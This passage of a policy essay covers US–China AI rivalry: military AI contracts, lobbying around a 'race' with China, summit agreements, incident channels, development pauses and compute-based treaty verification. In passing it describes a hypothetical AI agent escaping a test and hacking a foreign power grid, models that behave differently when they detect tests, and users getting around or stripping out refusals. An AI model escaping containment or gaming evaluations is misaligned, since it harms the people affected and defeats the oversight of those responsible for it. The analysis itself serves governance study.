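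OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it has the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a ban on high-stakes automated decisions. But its limit on weapons depends on what the law and Pentagon policy require. The current policy does not require a person to approve each strike, and Trump has ordered a new version. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed. It also says it can watch for violations because its models run only in the cloud, not on the weapons themselves. A model in a data center could still pick targets and send them to a drone, though an enemy could jam the connection.

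The ban on intentional surveillance was added in an amendment a few days after the first announcement. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The Intercept (2026) objected that the public had no proof of the protections the company described, and Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's assurances about surveillance misleading at best.

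Google's terms look weaker. They give the company no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions, according to The Information's reporting, cited in eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*. More than 580 Google employees had signed a letter urging the company to refuse the deal, The Next Web reports. In 2018 a similar protest led Google to let a contract for analyzing drone footage expire, but this time management signed a day after receiving the letter. Google had, however, dropped out of a $100 million drone-swarm contest in February after an internal ethics review.

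The War Department later announced agreements for "lawful operational use" on classified networks with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, SpaceX and the startup Reflection. In early May, Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as the only AI developer to have refused such terms.

With this many suppliers, one company's refusal achieves little. If each of eight companies had a 90% chance of insisting on a limit, and they decided independently, all eight would insist only 43% of the time. A law could bind them all, but Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) found no new legislation in place by late April. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) supports laws on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and says companies should help inform such decisions, "not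 make them alone".

### The race between American companies

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies. These companies compete for customers, investors and researchers, and a famous result helps a company attract all three.

The dispute over the Navier–Stokes solution that OpenAI published in September shows how bitter rivalry between companies can become. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also been using OpenAI's coding tool, and the company says his prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced its model. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which, unlike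 OpenAI's solution, does not require an outside force on the fluid.

Outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's account because the company holds the records. The underlying problem extends beyond mathematics, since scientists and engineers also type unpublished ideas into tools owned by companies that may be working on the same thing. Some of those ideas will have military uses.

Competition at home also weakens the argument that a large lead over China would give the United States time to be careful. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still have reasons to hurry even if every Chinese developer stopped work. A company that slows down alone, as Anthropic has promised to do, risks losing customers to the other two.

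### Who spread the idea of a race with China

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and three colleagues traced how, since 2017, the technology industry has used the idea of an AI race with China. One of them presented the findings in Transformer, drawing on congressional testimony, advertisements, policy submissions, contracts, political donations and officials' careers. The table gives some of their examples.

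| Year | Who | Claim about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | Restrictions would put American companies behind Chinese ones | Freedom to develop tools such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt | China's plans and progress should worry all Americans | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls |
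| 2024 | A campaign funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz | A California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill |
| 2025 | OpenAI | American AI must prevail over Chinese "autocratic" AI | Faster data center construction and looser copyright rules |

American fears of losing such a race emerged in 2017, after China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon cited these fears to oppose regulation, and defense companies cited them to seek contracts. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, for example, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and his company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. A US official who heard Altman's claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project later concluded it was a sales pitch.

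*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) describes Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024 where industry witnesses linked light regulation to American values and several senators then took up the argument. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that since the mid-2010s industry has used the idea of an arms race mainly to resist regulation. By 2025, companies were routinely using it this way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning to the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats.

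This evidence is stronger on who made the argument and what they stood to gain than on whether it changed any decision. California's governor did veto the safety bill in 2024, but his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models, regardless of how they were used. Officials also had reasons of their own. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces the idea largely to governments and policy experts who saw AI's military uses as vital to national security. Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for some of the policy work that the article describes as influencing the Biden administration.

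Warnings about China can be true even if the people making them profit from them. China's military is buying AI to use against American submarines and satellites, Chinese companies have very probably copied American models, and China wants control of Taiwan. Transformer accepts that some people who warn about China have legitimate concerns. A government would make a serious mistake if it ignored those concerns because Scale AI had made money from them.

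The evidence that Beijing is racing to build AGI is much weaker. Transformer notes that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a state AGI project would require.

The rivalry also doesn't settle which policies are wise. Anthropic cites China as a reason to restrict chip sales, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology abroad. The two can't both be right, and each policy would help the company that recommends it. Competition with China is a good reason to protect model weights from theft but a poor reason to skip safety tests, because an American model that fails dangerously would harm Americans first.

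Talk of a race can also affect China. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the White House's plan to win "global dominance" in AI had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. That is one person's account, but it fits Rendall and colleagues' warning about a self-fulfilling race.

### Money and advice in Washington

The companies and their investors now spend heavily on elections. In August 2025, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million. It supports candidates who favor the industry's agenda and opposes policies that it says would help China. Meta has started two funds of its own.

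People also move between the companies and the government. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, is a former managing director of Scale AI. Caroline Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, now works at OpenAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such moves give the government expertise it needs, but officials may end up judging former colleagues or future employers.

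On September 30 Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a study of future military technology. Its leaders include Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX has one of the eight classified agreements, and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril. Three watchdog groups have sued, arguing that the project breaks federal rules on open meetings and balanced membership. The judge called the project's work "entirely opaque" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The judge has not ruled on whether the project broke the law. MITRE, the nonprofit running the study, says taking part will give companies no advantage in winning contracts.

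### Companies and the state in China

Chinese AI companies are mostly privately run, but the state has far more power over them than the US government has over American ones. A 2017 law requires organizations to assist intelligence work. In 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from going public days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized them in a speech. The state also holds 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary, a stake that came with a board seat. No large Chinese company has fought the armed forces in court as Anthropic has, and military-civil fusion discourages such resistance.

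The state does not run these companies day to day, though. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) attributes China's rise in AI to industrial policy combined with strong technology companies, a large scientific workforce and a huge home market. The companies compete fiercely. After DeepSeek released a very cheap model in May 2024, Alibaba cut the price of one of its own models by 97%. They also have far less money than their American rivals. According to Transformer, Z.ai raised a total of around $2 billion from investors and its stock market debut, less than a sixth of what Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI.

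The US government tends to treat leading Chinese technology companies as extensions of the state. It put Huawei and the image-recognition company SenseTime on its trade blacklist in 2019 and added Z.ai in January 2025. The same month, the Pentagon listed Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, as a Chinese military company. Tencent called this a mistake. Some of these decisions have been poorly supported. In 2021, the phone maker Xiaomi challenged its listing in an American court, and the Pentagon agreed to remove the company after a judge found the evidence inadequate.

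Blacklisting can also strengthen the ties it is meant to punish, because a company that loses American suppliers and investors has to rely more on Chinese ones, including the state. Beijing could make the same argument about American companies, since eight of them have agreed to let the Pentagon use their technology for any lawful operation. Iran has already named Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as possible targets. A Chinese planner might conclude from the Anthropic case that American companies can refuse their government, or that the government punishes those that do.

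### How much control should the state have?

A contract is the mildest form of control. The government pays for a model and negotiates its terms, and either side can walk away. Those who want the government to have the final say argue that elected leaders, not executives, should decide how to fight. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company is free to criticize the government and decline its business, but that commanders can't plan around a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. This argument is strong against a company that could interfere during an operation, but weaker against conditions the government knows about before it signs.

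The opposing argument is that "lawful" is a low bar when the law is out of date. A rule written before AI could analyze millions of people's records may permit surveillance that legislators never considered. Company limits can fill the gap, but they depend on the views of whoever runs the company and can disappear when a competitor offers easier terms. Legislation would avoid both weaknesses but would need agreement in Congress.

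A government can go further and compel a company to cooperate. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president put military orders ahead of other orders, and administrations have used it for goods such as steel and medical supplies. In a war, it could give the armed forces priority access to chips and data centers. Using it against Anthropic would have been harder to defend in court, because the company would have had to provide its product on terms it had never offered, and perhaps retrain it. Forced cooperation also works poorly when the product depends on a few hundred researchers who can resign.

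Public ownership would bring AI closest to the nuclear model. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, though it envisioned long-term contracts with private companies more than a state laboratory. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted the same year that the US government would eventually run the most advanced work. The government could also take a partial stake in a company, as it did in August 2025 when it acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel.

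Supporters of a single public project can argue that it would end the race between American companies, put the technology under officials whom voters can remove, and make it easier to protect model weights from spies. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, having fewer teams usually makes a disaster less likely. But the president would then command both the armed forces and the strongest AI, and no company could refuse an unlawful or reckless use. OpenAI, which has an interest in staying private, warns that powerful AI controlled by any government risks concentrating power.

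The practical obstacles to a takeover are also large. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to keep them running during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authorization from Congress. Even with a new law, the Constitution requires the government to pay the owners fairly. Anthropic alone would cost about $2.2 trillion at its early December share price, more than the Pentagon's record budget request. A takeover would also alarm China more than any contract would. Beijing could no longer assume that American companies were mostly pursuing customers, and if it feared a bid for dominance, it would know which project to sabotage.

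## Agreements, verification and voluntary restraint

The United States and China could make their rivalry less dangerous without ending it. Possible restraints range from talks, which require almost no concessions, to treaties that let foreign inspectors into data centers. By December 2026 the two governments had agreed to some of the weakest restraints, but there was no public sign that they were negotiating an inspection treaty.

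| Restraint | What it could prevent | What it needs | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | Mistaken beliefs about the other side's aims | Officials with the authority to speak frankly | Agreed |
| Incident channel | Retaliation for an accident | Staff, a definition of an incident, evidence | Agreed, few details |
| Shared declarations | Uses that both sides already want to avoid | Precise wording | Some in writing, some only in officials' remarks |
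| Unilateral assurances | An attack by a frightened rival | A penalty for breaking them | Mostly proposals |
| Limits on development | Accidents caused by haste, sudden leads | A shared way to measure progress | One company's voluntary delay |
| Treaty with inspections | A secret race | Access to chips and data centers | Only proposals |

### Three meetings in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, where he and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on May 19 that they had also agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to People's Daily Online's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Researchers at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai thought the visit had helped give strategic talks on AI a more practical basis.

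Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced the firmest commitments. The two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported both commitments in nearly the same words in *Urgent* (2026). The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

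Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the Chinese account in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

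| Meeting | Written accounts | Officials' spoken accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A relationship of "strategic stability" | The governments will hold talks on AI (Guo) |
| Washington, September | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | The leaders will jointly prevent misuse of AI (Foreign Minister Wang Yi) |
| Shenzhen, November | An action plan for the whole relationship, to be drawn up later; Xi's call for human control of AI | Humans must take part in military decisions (Bessent); "joint guardrails" (Trump) |

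Wang's remark comes from Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

The military understanding is the most important of these and has the weakest basis. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included it. In a single interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions and operations. The narrower wording would allow a drone to choose and attack a single target by itself.

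Analysts disagree about what the meetings achieved. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, says in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that Beijing aimed "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Analysts cited by CBS News after the September visit found no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The White House had promised the next session of the AI dialogue by November, but apart from the leaders' own meeting, neither government appears to have published an account of such a session.

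Even vague talks can correct a serious mistake, such as an American belief that China is racing for AGI when it is not. But a government that was racing would also deny it, so each side will discount what the other says.

### What an incident channel could do

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and breaks into a Chinese power utility's network. Officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from American servers and might retaliate. A quick warning that explained how to block the agent could prevent retaliation.

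Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he had earlier suggested the two could discuss uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. But officials had not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert, as noted in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel also depends on companies reporting incidents quickly, because they would usually notice them before governments.

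A warning can only help if the other government answers the call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The government receiving a warning must also believe it, and may doubt it because the sender could be describing a deliberate attack as an accident. Technical evidence would make a warning more credible, but might reveal how the model or the company's security works.

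### Declarations and rules on autonomous weapons

A declaration gives officers and diplomats a standard to cite, but it can't stop a government that wants to break it. The most specific one on AI so far is the 2024 American and Chinese pledge to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The newspaper also called three-way arms control negotiations unfair and unrealistic at this stage, because China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the other two.

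On November 21, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft the text. Governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

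The conference works by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty. Supporters could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did with the 1997 ban on antipersonnel landmines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. Compliance would also be hard to check, because after an inspector leaves, a software update can switch the same drone from waiting for a person's approval to attacking without it.

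Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control for military AI, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They favor confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness rather than agreed limits. The two armed forces could, for example, tell each other how they test autonomous weapons before using them.

### Whether the two governments fear the same thing

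Stronger restraints are easier to agree on if both governments fear losing control of AI. In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

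The essay is good evidence that party officials can now discuss this danger openly, but weaker evidence of policy, since Beijing also has a diplomatic interest in appearing responsible. China's economic planning agency did say the same month that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering an AI system's whole life cycle.

Trump's position is less clear. In October he called warnings of existential danger "a hoax", but after the Shenzhen summit he said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", as quoted by KJZZ. At the summit he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reports. In game-theory models of the race, the government that worries less tends to speed up, which gives the other a reason to do the same.

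### How a leading country could reassure its rivals

A country can also try to reassure its rivals without waiting for an agreement. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince others that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. The aim would be to protect the United States, because a rival that expects to be destroyed may attack first. Patell and Guest claim only that this strategy deserves to be weighed against others, not that it is the best one.

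Such a promise is hard to believe because AI could make the United States so strong that the penalties that deter it today would no longer matter. The government's intentions could also change, either because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

A president could make the promise in public, so that breaking it would damage the country's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and a dominant country would need other countries' good opinion less.

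A gesture of goodwill that requires a large sacrifice works even less well. Suppose an aggressive government values dominance at 100 and gives up 30 to make the gesture. It ends up with 70 if it later seizes dominance and −30 if it keeps its promise. The 30 is gone either way, so the gesture does not affect the decision. An aggressive government would willingly make the gesture to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable.

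A deposit does better because the government gets it back only if it keeps its promise. With a deposit of 30, breaking the promise still brings 70, but keeping the promise brings 0 instead of −30. The deposit would have to exceed 100 to change the decision, and an AI boom could make any sum agreed today look trivial. Patell and Guest acknowledge that such schemes have little precedent.

The strongest assurance would make the threatening action impossible. Developers could build models that lack the most dangerous abilities, or that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. However, users often find ways around refusals, and anyone with the weights can remove them with little additional training. A model might also help build a successor without the same limits, or contribute to ordinary research that later produces a weapon. Chips that enforce limits on what a model can do could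 take several more years to develop.

American politics is another obstacle. The Pentagon won its appeal against Anthropic partly because Claude might refuse an order, and the same objection would apply to a model that refused to help violate a country's sovereignty.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure what will happen. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 90% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 90% chance that the United States would get it, and an 80% chance that it would then destroy their government. The chance of disaster is then 65%, slightly above the 60% at which war became the better choice in the earlier example of a nuclear-armed state. Lowering only the last figure to 70% reduces the chance of disaster to 57%, so reassurance that is far from complete could be enough to make war the worse choice.

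For the same reason, careless talk can do harm. The day after meeting Xi, Trump repeated his view that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times. Private companies' actions matter too, because rivals may see them as actions of the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program built by the private company DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

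### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller experiments continue. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

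Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. A small effect is plausible because other companies did not stop, and because Anthropic can use what it learns in the meantime to train a better model in January. The estimate depends on the forecasters' model of AI progress. It covers only the training delay, not whether six weeks of security work might make the next model harder to steal.

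The release pause protects the public from misuse, but it may widen the gap between what Anthropic has and what outsiders can test. A Chinese analyst could easily see it as secrecy. The 14-day wait is more relevant to an intelligence explosion, since it briefly interrupts the process of each model helping to build the next. The wait would be a noticeable delay for a company that took three months to go from one model to the next, and it would double the time if automated research cut that to two weeks.

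One company can't slow the whole field. If the leading American companies agreed to slow down together, they might break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. The US government could remove that obstacle, but Chinese developers would still be free to continue.

### Proposals to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

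Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a November 22 essay that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. He asked researchers to change course but did not call for a ban. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari shared the essay and called for a ban, saying it "can't wait until 2027".

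A ban on superintelligence would have to define it, but there is no agreed test. Lawmakers may act too late if they ban only the finished system, but a ban on its precursors may cover products already on sale, an objection that the magazine *Reason* made to the Sanders bill. Casar's version has a clearer target, but AI companies already use their models for research, so lawmakers would have to decide how much human involvement is enough.

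A purely American ban would also leave China free to continue. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, pausing alone can be rational only for a country that considers loss of control several times as bad as victory is good. Few American officials seem to hold that view, so a ban would probably need Chinese participation and a way to verify compliance.

### Checking a limit on training

Cold War inspectors measured physical things. Fujimoto and Benz describe how a 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. No instrument can distinguish a banned AI model from a permitted one in this way, because experts cannot yet inspect a model's weights and agree on what it will do.

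Compute is the nearest substitute. A few factories make nearly all advanced chips, so manufacturers could report each chip's serial number and buyer, and owners could report where they keep it. Inspectors could then check a random sample. If 1% of the chips reported at a site were missing, checking 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one gap (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Inspectors would need more than serial number stickers, though, since smugglers have already moved these onto dummy servers. A secret key built into each chip would be harder to fake.

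Inspectors would then visit the data centers. Satellites can find the largest ones by their buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. The wiring inside gives some indication of what the chips are used for, because pre-training a large model requires fast connections between thousands of chips, while answering users' questions requires them only within small groups.

Finally, the two countries could check the training itself. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals and record the training data. An inspector would repeat the training for one randomly chosen interval and check whether the result matched the next saved copy. A developer could not easily fake a training history that passed this test. But the inspector would need the weights and data, which a rival would want to steal. The two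 countries would therefore need a sealed facility that they both trusted and that reported only whether the developer had passed.

All of this applies only to declared sites. Patell and Guest point out that a rival would need to know both that the models it has been told about are safe and that no others exist. The second is harder to establish. Epoch AI's high estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China, for example, is more than five times its low estimate. Treaty negotiators would first have to persuade China to declare these chips, which it officially does not have.

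Post-training creates another gap in verification. In much of it, a model attempts tasks and a computer grades the results, which looks a lot like ordinary use and can take place at many sites. Inspectors who watched only for large pre-training runs would miss a growing share of training.

### When less compute is needed

Better algorithms weaken any limit based on compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 that averages 400 trillion operations a second completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so finishing a run at the limit in that time takes about 32,000 of them. The table shows how many chips would produce the same ability in later years if the trend continued and applied equally to smaller runs.

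| Years after the treaty | Operations needed | H100s needed for 90 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | 7.5 megawatts |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 | 1.3 megawatts |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | 0.2 megawatts |

Satellites could probably find the first of these sites. The last would use about as much electricity as a large supermarket.

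A limit on training compute can already miss models that advance the frontier. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less training compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. A treaty that capped training runs at the same level would have permitted them.

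Governments could lower the limit on training compute every year, but they would soon be inspecting universities and ordinary businesses. They could also restrict research into better algorithms. A draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 would do both. It would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, require monitoring of groups of more than 16 H100s, and prohibit some kinds of research. Inspectors can count chips, but to enforce a research ban they would need interviews, whistleblowers and spies. Limits based on what models can do would not depend on compute, but some models recognize tests and behave differently during them.

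Compute limits would still slow development. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, and a country needs many more to run millions of copies of a finished model. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" in AI research, even though algorithms have contributed more to recent progress. Even if a determined cheat could evade a limit after three years, governments would have those three years to find something better.

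### The case against restraint

The most obvious objection to an AI agreement is that the other side will cheat. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. It could hide much of the work in civilian laboratories because the same equipment makes vaccines. AI also has both civilian and military uses, and its results are easier to copy. But the Soviet example is a stronger argument against treaties without verification than against treaties in general, since the nuclear agreements of the period included ways to check compliance.

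Restraint also delays benefits. If AI would eventually lead to a treatment that saved a million lives a year, a one-year pause would lead to a million more deaths. Armed forces and power companies would wait longer for better defenses against hacking. After Shenzhen, Bessent argued that an American technological lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times. He also said that the agreement on military AI would not affect the competition. Washington evidently prefers restraints that, unlike a verified pause, would not threaten its lead.

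Ending a pause in AI training could also be dangerous. If companies kept buying chips and improving algorithms during the pause, the first models trained afterward could be much stronger than any before them, creating the sudden jump governments had hoped to avoid. A treaty could reduce this danger by limiting chip production and ending the pause in stages, though both would require even more inspection.

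Sarah Kreps's argument is an objection to slowing down. If the most dangerous period is the one in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, slowing down makes that period longer, and faster development could reduce the ambiguity. This objection is strong against an unverified pause, during which each government would wonder what the other was doing in secret, but much weaker against a pause with inspections, because each side would learn more about the other's programs than it knows now. Kreps's conclusion also assumes that AGI would settle the uncertainty. If Burdette and Demelash are right about the temptation to protect a monopoly, the danger might be greatest just after the ambiguity ended.
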